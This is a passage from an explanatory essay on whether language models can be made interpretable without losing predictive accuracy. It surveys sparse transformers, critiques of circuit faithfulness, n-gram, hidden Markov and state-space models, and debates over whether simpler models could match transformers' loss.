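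Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that current chips multiply fastest. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. Gao and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computing, but they argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not run them as efficiently as dense ones, because it would need room for wiring that can connect any weight to any unit. They do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way and hope instead for a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3.

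They also tried using a sparse model to help interpret a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match the computations of a finished dense model, along with simple translators between the two models' internal activity at each layer. When they changed the channel for quotation type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment of this kind worked less well. If the method improves, people may be able to read a model that nobody designed to be readable, but they would have to train a second model to match it.

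### What smaller circuits imply about the floor

A model with the same loss as the dense model could close a string using a circuit with a sixteenth of the edges. By this measure, about 94 per cent of the dense circuit was added difficulty. For this task, that contradicts 1a3orn's version of the floor claim, which was that deep learning adds little or nothing to the difficulty of its subject. These are small models and easy tasks, but 1a3orn's strong claim was supposed to hold in general.

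The result is consistent with a minimum total size. The two-part bound from the second section depends only on the data and the loss, so it gives the same minimum for a sparse and a dense model that predict equally well. Each circuit can shrink without the whole model shrinking, because the circuits can share fewer parts. For example, two networks might each have 1,000 connections and perform 100 behaviours. If each behaviour uses 160 connections in the first network and 10 in the second, the average connection takes part in 16 behaviours in the first and one in the second. Each behaviour is far easier to study in the second network, but both networks take equally long to write down.

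The description of a sparse network is also longer than the number of nonzero weights suggests, because it has to include their locations. Gao and colleagues estimate that the locations take roughly L₀ × log N bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N the total number. With 1 million nonzero weights among 1 billion, listing each location separately takes about 30 bits per weight, or 30 million bits in total, not counting the weights' values. (A more economical code would need about 11 bits per location.) Widening the network at a fixed L₀ makes this part of the description slightly longer, even while the circuits shrink. A network can therefore become easier to read while its description gets longer, a possibility that premise 4 omits.

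A defender of the floor claim can still point to how little information these models hold. A sparse model with 50 million nonzero weights, each with a 16-bit value and an 11-bit location, would take up at most 1.4 billion bits, whereas the estimate for a trillion tokens of human text was 90 billion. Nobody has shown that circuits stay small as a model stores the rest, and there is some evidence that they don't. When Gao and colleagues trained on more tokens, the loss fell but the circuits generally grew. For the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, and the researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful enough that networks will keep it. They also allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to the floor claim.

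### Whether the circuits are real

A small circuit is useful only if it is faithful to the whole network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short English stories, with one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

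Drori then found four signs that the pruning program was building circuits that the network had not been using.

The first came from a nonsense task, in which the program had to find a circuit that continued "when leo went to the woods," with "is" but continued the same sentence about Rita with "when". It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A circuit for the real pronoun task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but the program should not have found one at all.

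In another case, the pruned circuit left out a step that the full network used. The full network matched "she" to "rita" with a head that attended to the name. After pruning, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit still worked because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on everything except names. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One node responded positively to male names in the full network but negatively to female names after pruning.

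The last sign is the most worrying for anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour, because a pruned circuit can solve the task differently from the full network. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. Every sentence Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 found only this shortcut, which fails whenever both names have the same gender. The full network got 81 per cent of such sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

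Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which divides the network's activity at each position by the overall size of that activity. Deleting most of the nodes reduces that size, so the division makes the remaining activity larger. Nodes that used to supply a small part of the signal for the right answer can then supply all of it. When Drori held the divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger but did not reliably become faithful. They generalised better in one model and worse in another.

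Drori's procedure differed from the original in one important way, which was that it set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages. This usually gave smaller circuits, although a commenter who had run similar experiments had generally found the opposite. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not pass the strictest test, which requires a circuit to keep working when each supposedly irrelevant node is replaced with values it takes on other text, rather than with a single average.

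Another commenter proposed a test that is harder to cheat. An adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to delete, and a circuit passes only if it works whatever the adversary picks. The commenter also suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neuron circuits has the same weakness. If so, the small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B may also be less informative than they look.

Drori blames the pruning program, not the training method, and lists as a next step checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits once the program is fixed. Until then, the factor of 16 is uncertain, because the program may be biased toward one kind of model. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the circuit predicted a mistake that the whole network then made.

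### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted a single weight from a network without pruning the rest. They found the places in a text where the network's predictions changed most, then asked a language model to describe those places in a short Python function. For one weight in the sparse code model, the function returned "true" at the words `import` and `from`.

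A good description of a weight has to pass two checks. Suppose that deleting the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If the researchers restore it only where the description is true and the loss is 0.0001 above normal, the description accounts for 90 per cent of the effect. If they restore it only where the description is false and the loss is 0.00095 above normal, those places account for 5 per cent. The score is the lower of 90 and 95 (100 − 5), so it is 90 per cent. The second check catches descriptions that are too broad, and a further rule excludes any that are true at more than half of all positions. A weight counts as interpretable if it scores at least 75 per cent.

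These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass reliably over ten further samples of text.

| Model | One new sample of text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (from Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (from Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

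Sparse training therefore makes the parts of a network easier to read, and this evidence doesn't depend on the pruning program. It falls slightly short of the test that premise 4 requires because the researchers did not match the models' losses. The two models trained on short stories are the fairest pair to compare because they share an architecture and a training text.

Even in the best model, most nonzero weights failed. Some of them may have a clear role that a short function about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding whenever the text refers to a person. Even a description that passes only partly explains a weight, because it states when the weight matters but not what it does there. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models tested stayed the same.

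The readable weights can show detail that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero inputs include separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits.

### Removing weights afterwards

The benefit may come from training under the constraint rather than from having few weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, then trained it a little more to recover accuracy. With 70 per cent removed, the model came within a few points of its original accuracy, but with 90 per cent removed it lost about twenty points.

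For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reproduced the model's own decisions about that class, such as whether a photograph shows an American alligator. In models with 70 and 90 per cent of their weights pruned, the circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than in the original model. Removing the same shares of weights at random would shrink any fixed set of nodes by roughly as much. The circuits had slightly more nodes after pruning. The average circuit used 15 per cent of the 74,160 nodes in the original model, and between 420 and 620 more nodes in the pruned ones. Circuits for different classes also overlapped as much as they did in the original model.

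Features did not become clearer either. Single neurons and sparse autoencoder features were both worse at distinguishing one class from the others than in the original model, although the autoencoder features responded to slightly fewer classes. For the neurons, the extra training alone caused the decline, and pruning partly reversed it.

Zhang's results give reason to distrust edge counts, because a sparse network has fewer edges between any given nodes whether or not it works more simply. Gao and colleagues measured circuits in edges. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so the effect in language models is probably not just an artefact of counting edges. But Drori's main comparison let layer normalisation enlarge the surviving activity, and Zhang found that this can make the circuits of heavily pruned models look smaller than they should. Zhang prevented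 this by keeping the normalisation divisor at or above its value in the full model.

The vision study and the language studies differ in their data and in how many weights remain, so comparing them can't establish why sparsity helped in one case and not the other. A plausible reason is that a network trained with few connections from the start has to organise its computation around them, while removing the weakest connections from a trained network leaves its computation spread over many nodes.

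### Other constraints

In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes three properties a designer might want. With activation sparsity, each feature is active only occasionally. With circuit sparsity, most features have no connection to most others. Weight sparsity automatically produces circuit sparsity if the network's own neurons and channels serve as the features, and it guarantees that no interference weights remain. Gao calls its cost "terrible" and considers having to train a special model a drawback, but one he accepts for the sake of clean circuits.

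Activation sparsity is the older idea. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, in which the most active neurons in a layer suppress the others. It takes the exponential of each neuron's input, which exaggerates differences, then multiplies the input by its exponential's share of the layer's total. If three neurons receive 4, 1 and 1, they output about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. As Barez and colleagues recount, more neurons came to represent a single recognisable concept. But the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of many features as small values, which a later layer normalisation could amplify again. The model learned to rely on this loophole during training, and Drori later found the same one in pruning.

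*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) closed part of the loophole by setting the less active neurons to exactly zero. Its five-layer model learned from simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons that process one position at a time, and only the 8 most active can fire at any position. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, so the constraint multiplied the width by eight.

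To score each neuron, a language model described what made it fire, then used the description to sort 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. The sorting was 87 per cent accurate for the sparse model and 61 per cent for the dense one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A dense model with the full 8,192 neurons per layer reached only 67 per cent, so the extra width explains little of the gain.

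The same researchers trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. Two layers can therefore do nearly the same job in very different forms, one much harder to read than the other.

They also fitted a formula to the losses of 35 models of different widths and levels of sparsity. According to the formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layer 2.3 times wider offsets the increase. If the formula held for large models, making them wider could allow clearer neurons without a higher loss. However, the largest networks used to fit it had five layers, and they were trained on children's stories, which contain far less to learn than general text.

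Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, using already trained models with up to 7 billion weights. In an ordinary transformer, every attention head reads at least slightly from every earlier position. Draye and colleagues added a gate between each pair of positions that is either open or shut. They then trained each model further to keep as few gates open as possible while holding the loss below a target. The penalty on open gates rises when the loss is under the target and falls when the loss is over it.

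The average head used 0.22 per cent of its possible connections between positions in GPT-2 and 0.44 per cent in OLMo-7B, an open model. Explaining 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer on a small task required up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges than before. In one task, copying a repeated string of letters, the remaining heads showed a pattern known from earlier research, in which each token attends to the one it should copy, a fixed distance back.

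The three successful constraints compare as follows.

| Study | Constraint | Loss compared with the ordinary model | Gain in readability | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Few nonzero weights | About equal | Circuits with about 16 times fewer edges | 100 to 1,000 times more computing |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Few active neurons | Equal | Neuron descriptions right 87% of the time instead of 61% | Eight times as many neurons per layer |
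| Draye and colleagues | Few open attention gates | Higher by about 0.02 nats (GPT-2) and 0.04 nats (OLMo-7B) | Circuits with up to 100 times fewer edges | Further training of a finished model |

The readability figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The loss column is more relevant to premise 4, because a model could also become easier to read by forgetting part of its subject. By the rough formula in the second section, a very large network trained on a trillion tokens could hold only a little over half as much structure while its loss rose by only 0.04 nats. Forgetting might therefore explain a factor of about two in OLMo-7B, but hardly a factor of 100. Its subject probably didn't require most of the complexity in its attention.

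Sparse attention does not change the other half of the transformer, which includes the layers that Korznikov and colleagues made sparse. None of these studies combined all three constraints in one model of general text.

### Changing the parts instead of thinning them

Other designers replace the operations that make a network hard to analyse. In an ordinary layer, a unit such as a ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others, so the effect of a weight depends on which units happen to be on. A bilinear layer has no such switches. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, a unit might output

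(2*a* + *b*)(*a* − 3*b*) = 2*a*² − 5*ab* − 3*b*²

The expanded form shows exactly how each pair of inputs affects the output, whatever values the inputs take. Here *a* and *b* together always contribute −5*ab*. Researchers can therefore look for circuits in the weights of such a layer without running it on any text, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention analyses that do this.

The full list of coefficients is long. A layer with 12,288 inputs, the width of GPT-3, has about 75 million pairs of inputs for each output, and stacking layers produces products of more and more inputs. Each entry is easy to read, as in the list of birthplaces, but a person still needs a way to find the few that matter. The inputs may also be mixtures of features, and then an exact coefficient for *a* and *b* means little until someone finds out what *a* and *b* represent.

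Kolmogorov–Arnold networks go further by replacing the single weight on each connection with a learned curve. People can plot the curves and sometimes recognise a formula in them, and researchers have recovered known equations of physics this way. According to Barez and colleagues, these networks take more resources to train than ordinary ones, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of a large language model.

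Concept-based language models, such as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, are designed to address the missing labels by expressing predictions in terms of named concepts, so that a person can see which concepts contributed to a token and turn one up or down. The names would do for the model what Wentworth said variable names do for a causal diagram, provided that someone checks that the concept called "legal text" responds to legal text.

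The floor claim implies that a model restricted to a list of named concepts will have a higher loss if the list is too short for the subject. A designer can avoid this by adding a channel for whatever the names don't cover, but training may then put knowledge there, much as features ended up hidden in SoLU's quiet neurons. Researchers could test how well such a model avoids the problem by comparing its loss with that of an ordinary model trained on the same text, and by measuring how much its loss rises when the unnamed channel is disabled.

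## Whether simpler kinds of language model reach the same loss

The readable models in the previous section are all transformers with a constraint added. But 1a3orn's prediction covered any machine-learning model, and engineers have built other kinds of language model for decades, some of them almost completely transparent. So far, the more transparent a kind of model is, the more its loss exceeds a transformer's. People disagree about what that means, because there might be a good simple model that nobody knows how to find.

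### What a fair comparison needs

Perplexity per token depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text, since long tokens are harder to guess than short ones. Loss per byte avoids this problem. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 8 on tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a perplexity of 16 on tokens that average 6 bytes. Their losses are 3 and 4 bits per token but 0.75 and 0.67 bits per byte, so the second model predicts better. For this reason, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) warn in *Infini-gram* against comparing the perplexities of GPT-2 and Llama-2, which use different tokenizers.

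The models also have to be trained on the same text and tested on the same text. Two standard benchmarks made from Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, share their test articles, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that the second has a much larger vocabulary and training set. Many older benchmarks replace every word outside the vocabulary with one placeholder, which is easier to predict than the word itself. Copies of the test documents in the training text can also distort the comparison, especially for models that look up passages.

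*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) measures how simple a model is by counting the steps needed to build it from nothing, where each step is small enough for a person to follow. A step might change one coefficient in a linear model or add one question to a decision tree. The "price of interpretability" is the accuracy a designer gives up by limiting the number of steps.

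In their own example, a formula estimates a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, with both measurements rescaled. Introducing height first gives a partial model with an error of 1.13. Introducing weight first gives an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from using no model, because heavier children are usually older but the coefficient on weight is negative. Both routes reach the same formula in two steps, so the count doesn't reflect that the first is easier to follow.

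Bertsimas and colleagues apply the idea to linear models, trees and clusters, not to text. For language models, it helps to count the parts in the whole model separately from the parts a person has to read to follow one prediction. As with the list of a million birthplaces, a model can have a huge number of parts even if a person needs to read only a few of them to follow one prediction.

### Knowledge written by hand

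The easiest language model to interpret would be one whose knowledge people had entered by hand. The best-known attempt to enter knowledge this way on a large scale is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to state common sense in formal logic. Over four decades his team entered tens of millions of statements. A program draws conclusions from them and can list the steps of each deduction. But Cyc does not assign probabilities to text, so it has no loss to compare with a transformer's.

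Even a complete Cyc might predict text badly. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how often people guess the next token correctly and, in a second experiment, their perplexity. In both, people did consistently worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2-large, though they surely knew more about the world. Low loss probably depends on a huge number of slight preferences, such as how often a journalist writes "said" rather than "told", and few people could state those preferences as rules or give them the right probabilities.

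Explicit grammar has helped only a little. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling* describes a model that works out the structure of a sentence while predicting its next word. Mixing it with a model that counts three-word sequences, trained on the same 20 million words, gave a perplexity 10 per cent lower than that of the counting model alone, a reduction in loss of about 0.15 bits per word.

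### Counting word sequences

An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting what followed the same few words in its training text, and it stores no rules. Most n-gram models look back no more than four words, but the one that Liu and colleagues built uses the longest run of preceding words that also appears in its training text. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry's captain was educated at Trinity". The prediction goes as follows, with invented counts.

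1. The program searches the training text for the whole passage and finds no copy of it.
2. It drops the first word and searches again, and continues until something matches. The words "was educated at Trinity" occur 50 times.
3. It looks at the word after each match. "College" follows 45 times, "Hall" 4 times and "School" once.
4. It gives "College" a probability of 0.90, "Hall" 0.08, "School" 0.02 and every other word zero.

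The model's loss is 0.15 bits if the next word is "College" and 3.6 bits if it is "Hall". A reader who doubts the prediction can read the 50 documents it came from. No other model in this section has an explanation this complete and this certain to be faithful, although the explanation doesn't cover why people write about Trinity College.

If the next word is "Academy", the surprise is infinite, and so is the average over the whole text. Older n-gram models avoid this by smoothing, which moves some probability to words that have followed shorter matches. For example, a program might take nine-tenths of its prediction from the long match and one-tenth from the word "Trinity" alone. If "Academy" follows "Trinity" 2 per cent of the time, it gets a probability of at least 0.002 and a surprise of at most about 9 bits. A person can still read the prediction, but has to consult two sets of counts.

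Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens, which contain at least 2 quadrillion different sequences, far too many to store in a table. Instead, their program sorts every position in the text by the words that come after it, which groups all copies of a phrase into one block. In a text of 1.4 trillion tokens, it can find each end of that block in about 40 comparisons and count a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

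With 360 billion tokens to search, the model gave the true next token a probability above one half for 47 per cent of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29 per cent for a model limited to five-token sequences. The first model's figure rose above 75 per cent when at least 15 tokens of context matched. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts, such as the beginning of a person's or place's name. Matching the words that lead up to a fact is often not enough to identify the right fact.

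Liu and colleagues report no perplexity for their model alone because it gives some words a probability of zero. They mixed its predictions with those of neural networks. On the Pile, a large collection of varied text, the mixture lowered the perplexity of the largest GPT-2 from 14.61 to 9.93. For Llama-2 with 70 billion weights, a mixture using a larger index lowered it from 4.65 to 3.95, or about 0.24 bits per token. So a readable lookup contains useful information that even a fairly large network has not stored. But the gain was usually smaller for larger networks in the same family, and in early trials of text generation, the counts sometimes introduced completely irrelevant words.

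An older experiment shows that adding more counts improves a model less and less. *Beyond Word N-Grams* tests a model that stores word sequences in a tree and learns as it processes the Bible. With one node, which ignores context, the model's perplexity was 282.1. Perplexity fell to 84.6 with 7,573 nodes and to 55.9 with 76,688. The first 7,572 added nodes reduced the loss by about 1.7 bits per word, and the next 69,000 reduced it by only 0.6.

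### Adding a rule for copying

A count model has no counts for a name that first appears in the document it is predicting. If a novel introduces a Mrs Ockleford on page one, counts from other books won't predict "Ockleford" after "Mrs" on page two. Transformers solve this with induction heads, pairs of attention layers that search the current text for an earlier match for the current token and copy the token that followed it.

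Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, added a hand-built version of this rule to an n-gram model. This improved next-word prediction accuracy by up to 26 percentage points over other interpretable models. A revised version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), describes two ways to find a match. Exact matching looks for the same words, and fuzzy matching looks for a passage that a neural network rates as similar, so "the lawyer objected" might match "the attorney protested".

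The fuzzy matcher is itself a small transformer. A person can see which earlier passage the model copied from, but has to interpret a network to learn why the matcher rated that passage as similar. The model's improvement over plain counts therefore comes partly from the kind of component it was meant to replace, although that component is confined to one part of the model and has a function that people can state.

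Transformers partly rely on methods close to counting. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction-head circuit can combine matches of different quality in ways that resemble the smoothing in older n-gram models. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compares the predictions of transformers with simple rules based on counts. On short children's stories, the transformer's most probable next token matched that of the best-fitting rule 79 per cent of the time. But the best-fitting rule is chosen using the transformer's prediction, so the rules do not amount to a model that predicts equally well, and someone would still have to explain how to choose among them.

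Building this counting into a transformer can also improve it. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports that adding attention heads designed to match sequences of several tokens lowered the perplexity of a 340-million-weight transformer by 6.7 per cent. At that size, the transformer had not learned to match these sequences well enough from text alone.

### Hidden states

A hidden Markov model summarises everything it has read in a single numbered state. One table gives the probability of each word in each state, and another gives the probability of moving from one state to the next. For example, state 12 might produce the days of the week and usually lead to state 40, which produces punctuation. Anyone can read both tables, and a standard algorithm calculates exactly how likely the model was to be in each state at each word.

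In *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, Chiu and Rush (2020) trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states, far more than most earlier attempts. They compared its test perplexity with that of a model based on smoothed counts of word sequences and two LSTMs, a kind of recurrent neural network that was standard before transformers. All four models used the same vocabulary on each benchmark, so comparing their perplexity per word is fair.

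| Model | Memory of earlier words | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed five-word counts | The last four words | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| Hidden Markov model | One of 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| Small LSTM | Two layers of 256 units | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| Large, carefully tuned LSTM | Many more units | 57.3 | 65.8 |

On Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, the hidden Markov model needs about 0.3 fewer bits per word than the counts, and the large LSTM needs a full bit less than that. Chiu and Rush generated the entries of the hidden Markov model's tables with a small neural network, so that what was learned for one state also applied to similar ones. The finished tables are readable with or without this network, but in a test with half as many states, filling in the entries separately required 423 million weights instead of 7.2 million and raised the validation perplexity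 from 134 to 169.

The state of a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states can carry at most 15 bits about the preceding text. In Chiu and Rush's design, each word can come from only 256 of those states, so the state adds at most 8 bits once the current word is known. Recording which of 1,000 topics a passage is about would take 10 bits. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states and, unless transitions between states are restricted, quadruples the size of the transition table. A neural network can record another yes-or-no property by adding a unit, or a direction that overlaps with existing ones, without doubling in size.

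Probabilistic circuits are a family of models that includes hidden Markov models. They compute the probability of a text using sums, which mix alternatives, and products, which combine separate parts of the text. Restrictions on which parts a sum or product can combine make it possible to answer certain hard questions exactly with little computation. For example, a program can calculate the probability that the fifth word is "bank" given only the first and last words, which would take a great deal of computation with a transformer.

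Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, replaced the dense tables in such a model with structured sparse ones, which let them increase the number of hidden states to 524,288. On text8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space, the enlarged model's loss was 1.57 bits per character. An ordinary hidden Markov model reached 1.69, and an earlier study measured about 1.23 for a standard transformer. Each doubling of the number of states helped less than the one before. In one series, the loss fell from 2.14 with 4,096 states to 2.01, 1.90 and then 1.81 with 32,768.

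The gap was wider on the One Billion Word benchmark, which uses a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The new model's perplexity was 190.34, compared with 320.78 for the ordinary hidden Markov model and at most 40.24 for the better of two diffusion models, neural networks that produce text by gradually removing noise. The new model therefore trails the better diffusion model by more than 2 bits per token. Its half a million states carry 19 bits, so here too its architecture lets it store little about a passage's subject. If the floor claim is true, we would expect this result from an architecture that cannot hold enough of the subject, but the result doesn't show that a model with enough room must be hard to interpret.

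### Recurrent and state-space models

Recurrent networks also compress the past into a state of fixed size, but the state is a list of numbers rather than one option from a set. The network updates this list by combining it with each new token. State-space models such as Mamba use a simpler update that makes them quick to train, and the current token determines how much of the old state they keep.

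These models come close to transformers in loss. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who introduced Mamba in 2023, trained Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion weights on the Pile. The largest reached a perplexity of 6.22, while Pythia, a transformer of the same size with the same tokenizer and about as much training, reached 6.73. Pythia was not the strongest transformer design available, but in a separate series of smaller models, Mamba roughly matched an improved transformer. So a model doesn't need the transformer architecture to reach low loss.

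Mamba keeps everything it remembers in one fixed-size state, which might make it easier to study. But training determines what each number in the state records, and as the text grows, more information has to share the same numbers. A transformer keeps a separate record for every earlier position, and its attention at least shows which positions it read. One commenter under 1a3orn's post argued that transformers are too general, mixing many jobs in the same operations, and that a recurrent model with a well-partitioned state could do more with fewer resources, but Mamba's state has no such partition.

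The fixed size also makes prediction worse. Samy Jelassi and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers are much better than state-space models at copying long passages from their input, because a fixed-size state cannot hold an arbitrarily long text. Designers often add some attention layers to fix this. The models that nearly match transformers thus share the properties that make transformers hard to interpret: dense weights, unlabelled units and features that training spreads across many numbers.

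### Whether the models have to be so large

Recent progress has mostly made language models smaller without making them a simpler kind of model. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Chaojun Xiao and colleagues measured capability per weight. They trained a series of reference models and estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match another model's benchmark scores. A 2-billion-weight model that scores as well as a 4-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2. Among open models released in 2023 and 2024, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

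At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about twelvefold a year. GPT-3 was therefore much larger than its subject required. But benchmark scores are a narrower test than loss, and a developer can raise them by choosing training text that resembles the questions. A small network can also be hard to understand, like the 432-weight one in *AlgZoo*.

The trend also has to stop eventually, because each weight can store only a limited amount of information. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained transformers on invented biographies, much like the list of birthplaces, so they knew exactly how many bits of factual information the text contained. Across a wide range of sizes, the networks stored roughly 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures they stored about 1. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the amount, and at 1,000 exposures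 different transformer designs stored about the same amount. John Morris and colleagues (2025) used random strings and estimated a limit closer to 3.6 bits per weight.

Storing the 90 billion bits of structure estimated earlier for a trillion tokens of text would take 45 billion weights at 2 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could store 16 billion bits, about the amount the same estimate gives for a loss 0.23 bits per token higher. The two methods measure different things, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that small models match large ones on tests by leaving out many rare facts, each of which hardly affects the average.

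A designer can instead move facts out of the network and into an index of text. Llama-2 with 13 billion weights, combined with Liu and colleagues' index, had a perplexity of 4.42 on the Pile, lower than the 4.65 of the 70-billion-weight model alone. The index covers 1.8 trillion tokens at 7 bytes each, or nearly 13 terabytes. That is about ninety times the size of the larger network at 16 bits per weight. The combination is therefore much more complex by description length, but most of it is text that anyone can search.

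Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2026, adds a very large lookup table to the network and trains the two together. The program calculates an address from the last two or three tokens and fetches the list of numbers stored there. A gate controls how much of that list enters the network's activity. DeepSeek compared networks with the same number of weights and the same amount of computing per token. Giving roughly a fifth of the spare weights to the table, instead of to the network's other optional parts, lowered the loss from about 1.725 to 1.711 nats per token.

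With the Engram table switched off, a 27-billion-weight model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its score on tests of factual knowledge but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. The model therefore relied on the table for much of its recall of facts, and adding the table did not raise the loss. A person can work out which phrases lead to a given entry, which is impossible for an ordinary weight. However, several phrases can share an entry, and the entry is a list of numbers that can't be read on its own because its meaning depends on the layers that use it.

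### Whether a simpler model exists, and whether anyone could find it

The commenter was probably right that some possible model is simpler than GPT-4 and predicts at least as well. Turner and colleagues deleted 70 per cent of a small network's virtual weights with almost no effect, which showed that training doesn't produce the simplest model with a given loss. But the result doesn't show how much simpler a model could be, and no program can compute the minimum complexity.

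In reply to another critic, 1a3orn distinguished between something existing and its being findable, and that distinction applies here. The equivalent decision tree for a ReLU network tests whether each unit's input is positive, because the network is a linear formula once those results are fixed. With 100 units, a reader might have to follow only 100 tests to trace one prediction, but the tree can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ end points. There isn't enough human writing to give a tree-learning program even one example for each end point. The network can learn the same function because what each unit learns applies across all those cases.

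A critic offered chess as a counterexample. Before neural networks, chess programs evaluated positions with hand-written rules that counted the pieces and then adjusted for factors such as an exposed king or a doubled pawn. People found these rules within a few decades, and in 1997 Deep Blue used a hand-written evaluation to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The critic expected that such rules would have kept improving if neural networks had not displaced them, and predicted the same for AI in general, but mainly in a world that had given up on neural networks.

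Chess provides evidence for both sides. Programs with readable, hand-written evaluations played at a superhuman level, so a worse evaluation can still be useful. But Stockfish, a leading chess program, became much stronger when its developers added a small neural network in 2020, and by 2024 they had removed the hand-written rules. Chess programs could also make up for a crude evaluation by searching millions of positions. A language model has no comparable way to check its guesses, and even small errors in its probabilities affect its loss.

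Another of the critic's allies argued that finding a readable model cannot require more computing than training does, because gradient descent already finds the algorithm that interpretability researchers later recover. The ally added that people who understood the domain might need fewer steps, since gradient descent searches without that understanding. This argument assumes that the trained network contains a readable algorithm, which is uncertain because researchers have not fully explained even tiny networks. If the network instead contains an enormous number of small, interacting rules, recovering them would not produce a tidy program.

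In a later discussion, a former robotics programmer took the opposing view and challenged readers to write a function that counts the palm trees in a photograph, given as a grid of coloured dots. The programmer argued that any function that succeeds will itself be a huge table of numbers with complications added, because the category has no sharp edges. A vast team of superhumanly able programmers might hard-code a chatbot, but it would fail in situations that nobody had anticipated. Someone replied that classical logic can't handle fuzzy categories but other mathematical languages that people could reason in might, though nobody in the exchange could name one for text.

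Hidden Markov models fail because a single state carries too few bits, and cleverer training will not change that. Cyc and the abandoned chess rules show how slowly people write knowledge down, which reflects limits on labor and funding. The floor claim is that no readable model can match a transformer's loss. Neither kind of failure bears directly on that claim, but both support 1a3orn's more practical advice not to count on finding such a model.

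### The argument that simple models are common

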